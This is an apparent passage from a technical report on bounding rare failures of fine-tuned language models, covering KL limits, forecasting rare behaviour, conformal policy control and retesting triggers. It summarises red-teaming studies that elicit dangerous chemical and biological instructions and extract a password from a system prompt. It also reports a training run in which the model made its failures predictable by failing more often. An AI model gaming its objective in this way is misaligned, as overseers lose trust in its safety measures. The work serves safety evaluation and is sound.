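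The KL for one token can't be multiplied by the length of the response to get the total, because KL varies from token to token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared reasoning models with their base models, token by token, on mathematics problems. KL was largest at the start of the response and fell sharply afterwards. The choice of token also affects comparisons between methods. In Schwarzer and Niekum's main experiment, ordinary safety training changed the first generated token, which opens the model's thinking section, over a hundred times as much as their method did. With thinking switched off, the ratio at the first token of the reply was only about 2.

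Some papers choose a measure that suits their purpose but would not support a certificate. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. This divergence never exceeds log 2, which the paper considers an advantage because extreme values cannot dominate when results are averaged. A guarantee about rare failures, however, depends on those extreme values.

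Researchers have measured whole-response KL in smaller experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted checkpoints of their PPO and GRPO runs against it, on a scale that reached about 9 nats for the safety task. Papers on larger recent models seldom report a comparable number.

Even a whole-response figure is usually an average over prompts, as Amini and colleagues note. Suppose the tuned model is identical to the base model except on one prompt in 1,000, where a failure with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes certain. The KL is 9.2 nats on those prompts but averages only 0.009 over all prompts. A sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case the measured KL would be zero. The average failure rate is about 0.1%, but anyone who sends one of those prompts always gets a failure. An evaluator who cares about a particular group of prompts, such as questions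 about medication, has to measure the divergence and the base failure rate separately for that group.

### Evaluators without log-probabilities

Outside evaluators often have only the text that a model returns. They can sample from both models and compare how often each produces a particular kind of output. By the data-processing inequality, any difference gives a lower limit on the divergence, but no number of samples gives an upper limit. If one in 100,000 of a tuned model's replies is an output that the base model would never produce, the tuned model's KL divergence from the base model is infinite, yet a sample of 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of not containing that output.

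For best-of-n, the evaluator needs only n, which the developer can disclose and an auditor can check in the serving code. For soft best-of-n, the evaluator needs only the rewards of base model replies. The estimator of Monteiro Paes and colleagues also uses only rewards, but it describes the ideal tilted distribution, and a trained model can be much further from the base model than that distribution is.

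For a fine-tuned model, the developer could calculate the ratios privately and publish a summary, such as the share of replies with a ratio above 10. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer or have an auditor watch the calculation. An outside evaluator with access to the tuned model will usually learn more by testing it directly, since that requires no log-probabilities.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

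The rule of three uses only whether each reply was a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use information about near misses in a test to predict failures that the test was too small to contain. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a p of one in a million.

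The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the line puts the top 1 in 100 prompts at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p by two-thirds. The forecast for p is about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

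In their main experiments, they tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A red-teaming model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, for their forecasts and for those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

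| Forecast | Error of the tail line | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target output (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and 90,000 new ones, 86% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from the tail line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

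Most of these results used the probability of one specific text or keyword, which requires log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when some query would succeed more than half the time. Outside evaluators could use this method, but it needs many samples per query.

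The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of query, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. A certificate needs a confidence level, so a forecast can't replace 3/m in it. But if the near misses are rising quickly towards failure, a forecast can still show that a clean test is less reassuring than it looks.

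### A small KL with a much worse tail

A forecast for the base model need not hold for a tuned model, even a very close one. Call the risk score that one case in N exceeds the one-in-N score. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that for any KL limit, however small, and any gap D, two distributions of risk scores can satisfy the limit while their one-in-N scores differ by at least D, if N is large enough.

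In their construction, the first distribution is exponential, so its one-in-N score is log N. The second is the same except that a share 2/N of its probability moves to scores above log N + D. Its one-in-N score is therefore at least log N + D, and

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{3}{N}\log\left(1+2e^{D}\right)$$

For N = 1,000,000 and D = 10, the KL is at most 0.00003 nats. Schwarzer and Niekum compare test prompts with deployment prompts, but the same mathematics applies to a base and a tuned model if the score measures how harmful each output is. This result is consistent with the earlier limits on failure rates. A small KL keeps severe outputs rare, but a rate of two severe outputs in a million is enough to change the worst output in a million by any amount.

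A limit on the ratio between the tails avoids this. If the tuned model exceeds every high level of harm at most ρ times as often as the base model, its one-in-N output is no worse than the base model's one-in-ρN output. A likelihood-ratio cap gives such a ρ directly. For best-of-16, ρ is 16, so the evaluator can forecast the base model's worst output in 16 million and use that forecast for the worst of one million outputs from the deployed system. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that the forecast is still not an upper confidence limit.

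### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

Jones and colleagues' method can fail even when the model and the prompt distribution stay the same, if the test happens to contain none of a rare and risky kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting method can't fix this, so they propose training the model instead.

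The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. It fits the line to the test set, measures how far the highest deployment scores fall from it, and trains the model to reduce the squared error. However, a model could also make its failures predictable by failing more often. In a run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

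In one experiment, a system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and users tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of attempts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 attempts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second experiment, an agent crossed a grid with rare layouts full of traps. The table shows the factor by which squared forecast error fell on new tasks.

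| | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast without training | below 6 | 6 |
| Training only to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

In the grid, training only to reduce risk did as well as the method until both were combined with a correction to the forecast, after which it reached 26. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. The gentler version of the method, which produced the small KL values above, reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts.

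Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none. If the replies are treated as independent, the rule of three puts the trained model's leak rate below about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence, for the kinds of attack they sampled.

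## Conformal policy control: setting the permitted deviation from test data

Most of the limits on failure rates derived so far assume that a given deviation raises the failure rate as much as it can. Prinster and colleagues' method, *conformal policy control*, relies more on test records. It checks how much more likely the tuned model makes the failures that the base model produced, and uses this to set the largest deviation the developer can allow.

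### Choosing the largest permitted ratio

The developer starts with a base model whose average loss is at most a tolerated level δ. The loss can be any score from 0 to a maximum B. The developer runs the base model, records the loss of each output and sets some of the records aside as *calibration data*. The tuned model can be trained by any method that does not use those records.

The method then defines a range of models between the two. For a given number β, it takes the smaller of Q(y) and βP(y) for every output and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

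$$Q_\beta(y) = \frac{\min\left(Q(y),\, \beta P(y)\right)}{\psi}, \qquad \psi = \sum_{y'} \min\left(Q(y'),\, \beta P(y')\right)$$

A very small β gives the base model and a very large one gives the tuned model. Because of the rescaling, the likelihood-ratio cap is β/ψ, which can be larger than β.

To estimate the average loss of this clipped model, the method weights each recorded loss Lᵢ by wᵢ = Q_β(yᵢ)/P(yᵢ). It also adds one imaginary record for the next output, which nobody has seen yet, and gives it the largest possible loss B and the largest possible weight w_max:

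$$\text{estimated loss} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}$$

The search starts at the smallest β, moves upwards and stops as soon as the estimate exceeds δ. The developer uses the last β that passed.

In the three-answer example, suppose the tuned model is the tilted one, which gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. The calibration data contain 800 plain answers, 190 polished ones and 10 harmful ones, and the developer tolerates a failure rate of 5%.

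| β | Estimated failure rate | Actual failure rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (base model) | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.23 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.08 |
| 20 (tuned model) | 21% | 20% | −0.67 |

The search stops at β = 4 and returns β = 3, though with finer steps it would return about 3.8. The clipped model has a higher average true reward than either original model, although the developer only had to label which answers were harmful.

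The system deploys the clipped model by rejection sampling. It draws an answer y from the tuned model and accepts it with probability βP(y)/Q(y), or always if that ratio is above 1. With β = 3, it accepts every plain or polished answer but only 15% of harmful ones, and 83% of draws overall. The system could instead draw from the base model, which is more efficient when β is small, but here it would accept only 28% of draws. The developer can later change δ without retraining either model.

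### Why choosing β from the same data causes bias

A developer who picks the most aggressive β that looks safe will tend to pick one whose estimated loss happens to be too low, even if the estimate for any single β is accurate on average.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a simple case of this. Suppose a developer has 100 test cases and tolerates a failure rate of 10%. Fifty of the available settings have a true failure rate of 15%, and the most cautious one never fails. The developer adds one imaginary failure to each setting's count, so a setting passes if it failed at most nine times in testing. Each unsafe setting has only a 5.5% chance of passing, but if their results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the fifty passes. The average failure rate of the chosen setting is then 14%. With 1,000 test cases, an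 unsafe setting would almost never pass. In policy control, the estimates for neighbouring values of β use the same records, so they rise and fall together, which makes the problem milder.

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2024, avoids this bias when a more cautious setting can never increase the loss on any case. For example, a system might list possible diagnoses, with the loss being the share of correct diagnoses missing from the list. A longer list can't miss more of them. From n calibration cases, the method chooses the least cautious setting for which

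$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n L_i + B}{n+1} \le \delta$$

To see why this works, suppose the developer also knew the loss on the next case and chose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most δ over all n + 1 cases. Each of those cases is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next case would be at most δ. The real method replaces the unknown loss with B, so it always chooses a setting at least as cautious. Extra caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss under the real method is also at most δ.

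The last step fails in policy control. β affects the probability of a harmful answer but not how harmful it is. The failure rate also does not always rise with β, so a lower, more cautious β can have a higher failure rate. Suppose tuning makes a harmful answer 1.5 times as likely and a good answer 5 times as likely. Raising β to 1.5 makes the harmful answer more common, but raising β further makes that answer less common because the good answer keeps gaining probability.

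### Stability in place of monotone loss

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the original proof has two parts. First, a monotone loss makes the choice of setting *stable*, meaning that adding or removing one case does not raise the average loss. Second, this stability gives the guarantee. The guarantee can therefore hold without a monotone loss if something else makes the choice stable.

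Prinster and colleagues, working at the same time, use a different kind of stability together with the upward search. The search helps because a lucky estimate at a high β no longer counts if a lower β has already failed. It is not enough by itself, and they construct a case with three equally likely loss functions in which a search of this kind has an average loss of 1.5 times the target. Their theorem therefore includes a term for instability:

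$$\text{average loss} \le \delta + \max(\delta,\, B-\delta)\, s$$

Here s is the expected proportional change in the chosen β when one calibration record is swapped for another. The bound works because, with clipping, a 1% change in β changes any output's probability by at most about 1%, whichever two models the developer started with.

For rare failures, the extra term can be as large as the target. Suppose the company has 30,000 conversations, one of which is a failure, and tolerates a failure rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that its tuned model makes that failure as much more likely as the cap allows. Removing that record would roughly double the permitted cap. The record has only about 0.1% of the total weight, so s is about 0.001, and the theorem limits the average failure rate to about 0.2%.

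Aldirawi and colleagues offer a correction that does not depend on stability. For a finite list of settings and a loss between 0 and 1, they bound how far the average loss can exceed the target. With 100 settings and 10,000 cases, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points, and lowering this bound to 0.1 points would take about 3.2 million cases. They also prove that, with m settings and n cases, the excess under the ordinary selection rule cannot in general shrink faster than √(log m/n). Their main result covers settings that change the loss, so it does not apply directly to a setting that changes the model.

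### What the guarantee averages over

The theorem limits the loss averaged over prompts, outputs and the random draw of calibration data. The loss can exceed that limit for a particular prompt, or for the β that a particular calibration set produces.

The company's clean test shows the difference. The test found no failures in 30,000 conversations, so only the imaginary record contributes to the estimate, and a tolerance of 0.1% permits a cap of about 30. The test cannot rule out a base failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which tuning within that cap could raise to 0.3%. But at that base rate, the company would find three failures on average, and only 5% of tests would be clean. If a test finds k failures and tuning raises all of them to the cap, the permitted cap is about 30/(k + 1). Averaged over all possible tests, the deployed failure rate is about 0.095%, just within the tolerance.

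The guarantee assumes that the base model's true average loss is at most δ, which the method does not prove, and that the loss has a known maximum. The developer must also be able to calculate the probability of every complete output under both models, and neither model can give zero probability to an output that the other can produce. Mixing a small share of the base model into the tuned one is an easy way to help meet this last condition.

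The theorem also requires exact weights. If the base model produced all the records, these are the ratios given above. After several rounds of deployment and retraining, each model depends on earlier records, and the exact weights involve a sum over every possible ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate these weights by treating all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past models. They also estimate w_max from a sample, whose largest ratio can be below the true maximum. A developer could instead use β/ψ, which no weight can exceed. ψ is the average acceptance probability for draws from the tuned model, so ordinary sampling can estimate it well.

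Finally, the prompts and the losses they lead to must stay the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures what happens when they change, for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. On CLINC, a set of user requests, the precision of an old setting fell to 75% when the share of requests outside the system's scope changed to 30%. Exact reweighting raised precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. Reweighting by the inputs cannot help if the same inputs start to have different outcomes. With 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

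### The experiments

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The medical one tested their extension of conformal risk control to non-monotone losses, without changing the model. It used about 4,850 health questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The system removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise with the threshold, because a stricter threshold may remove true claims and leave false ones.

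The experiment used 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, with 200 possible thresholds and 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, *learn then test*, checks each threshold with a statistical test and gives a high-probability guarantee. The other replaces each loss with a larger one that is monotone.

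The second experiment used policy control for *active learning*, where a system chooses the data to label next. The datasets covered robot arm movements, aerofoil noise and medical spending. The system started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, favouring those whose values it could predict least well. The researchers labelled some records infeasible, mostly those that departed from the main pattern in the data, so this selection rule made violations more likely. Policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, possibly because infeasible records had noisier labels.

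The third experiment was a stand-in for designing biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function scored them for containing four hidden patterns. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible. The base model learned from sequences found by a genetic algorithm, then went through 20 rounds of preference training. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen target with it. Targets above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts.

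These results show that the method can regulate common failures, even with approximate weights, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. The two policy-control experiments used targets of 20% and higher, and an additional test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem used 40%. A developer who wants fewer than one harmful reply in 1,000 needs far more calibration data, and the tuned model's long replies may have much larger ratios than these short outputs.

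### Comparison with a fixed budget

A fixed likelihood-ratio cap must be set as if the tuned model makes every failure as much more likely as the cap allows. Conformal policy control can instead use the actual ratios for recorded failures. Suppose the company finds ten failures in 100,000 conversations and tolerates a failure rate of 0.1%. With 95% confidence, the base failure rate is below 1.7 in 10,000, so the fixed cap is 5.9. If the tuned model makes none of the ten recorded failures more likely, conformal policy control permits a cap of about 90. If it raises the likelihood of all ten by as much as the cap allows, the cap is about 9.

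When the test records no failures, there is nothing to reweight, and this advantage disappears. The method still permits a cap of 30 in the company's case, compared with 10 for the fixed budget, but only because its guarantee holds on average, while the fixed budget's holds with 95% confidence.

Failures absent from the calibration data affect the estimate only through the imaginary record. If the tuned model makes a new kind of harmful reply more likely, that reply's actual loss cannot raise the estimate, so the cap is the only protection. The imaginary record also makes the tolerated average loss harder to meet when severe losses are included. If the company counts one catastrophe as 1,000 ordinary failures, B becomes 1,000. With 30,000 records and a tolerated average loss of 0.001, even the base model would not pass.

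A cap can also remove much of the benefit of tuning. Suppose nearly all the tuned model's replies have a style that the base model uses once in 150 replies. With a cap of 30, even a harmless style of this kind can make up at most 20% of the deployed system's replies. A quantilizer has the same restriction, but its cap comes from an assumed level of harm rather than from the losses of recorded outputs.

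### Control with high probability

A company that deploys one model may care more about whether that model is safe than about the average risk across all the calibration sets it might have drawn. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, under which the deployed model's average loss has at most a chosen chance, such as 5%, of exceeding the tolerance.

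Their method starts with a finite list of candidate models and estimates the loss of each from reweighted records. It then sets a safety margin to cover the most that any of these estimates is likely to understate the true loss. It multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, finds the largest total error among the candidates, and repeats this many times. The margin is the 95th percentile of these largest errors. The developer can deploy any candidate whose estimated loss plus the margin is within the tolerance. If none qualifies, the system uses a fallback model already known to be safe.

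The margin covers every candidate at once, so choosing among them adds no further bias. But one very aggressive candidate can increase the margin for the whole list and so disqualify the cautious ones.

The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as the amount of data grows. For a clean test of n records and a candidate identical to the base model, the calculation gives a 95% limit of about 2.6/n, slightly below the correct 3/n. The theory requires every action to have some fixed minimum probability under every model. A system choosing among a few treatments can meet this condition, but a model writing long replies cannot if each complete reply counts as an action. The method also gives the imaginary record the weight of a randomly drawn output, so it may miss the largest ratio.

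Guo and colleagues repeated the medical test with 1,000 random splits and required 80% confidence. Their method met the requirement at every target. The earlier method from Prinster and colleagues was less cautious but exceeded the target too often, because its guarantee covers only the average. The Learn then Test method was reliable but much more cautious. In another test, a language model could answer or decline questions from SafetyBench, a safety benchmark. Guo and colleagues' method kept the error rate within 10% with the required 80% confidence. The models in this test were a fixed series of training checkpoints, so results from earlier rounds did not influence later training.

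Developers can also apply conformal risk control to whole models. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses test results from 500 other controllers to decide whether a new industrial controller is safe enough. Its guarantee limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10%, and in simulations 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe. The guarantee assumes that the new controller is like a random draw from the same population as the others, so it fails if the developer picked the controller for its high reward, as is usual with an optimised model.

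### Existing triggers for new tests

Rules for when a changed model needs a new assessment have used simpler measures than these. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This status brings legal duties but is not itself a testing rule. Compute and time are easy to record, but they do not measure how much the model's outputs have changed. A short fine-tuning run could make one kind of harmful reply a thousand times as likely and stay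 below all these thresholds.
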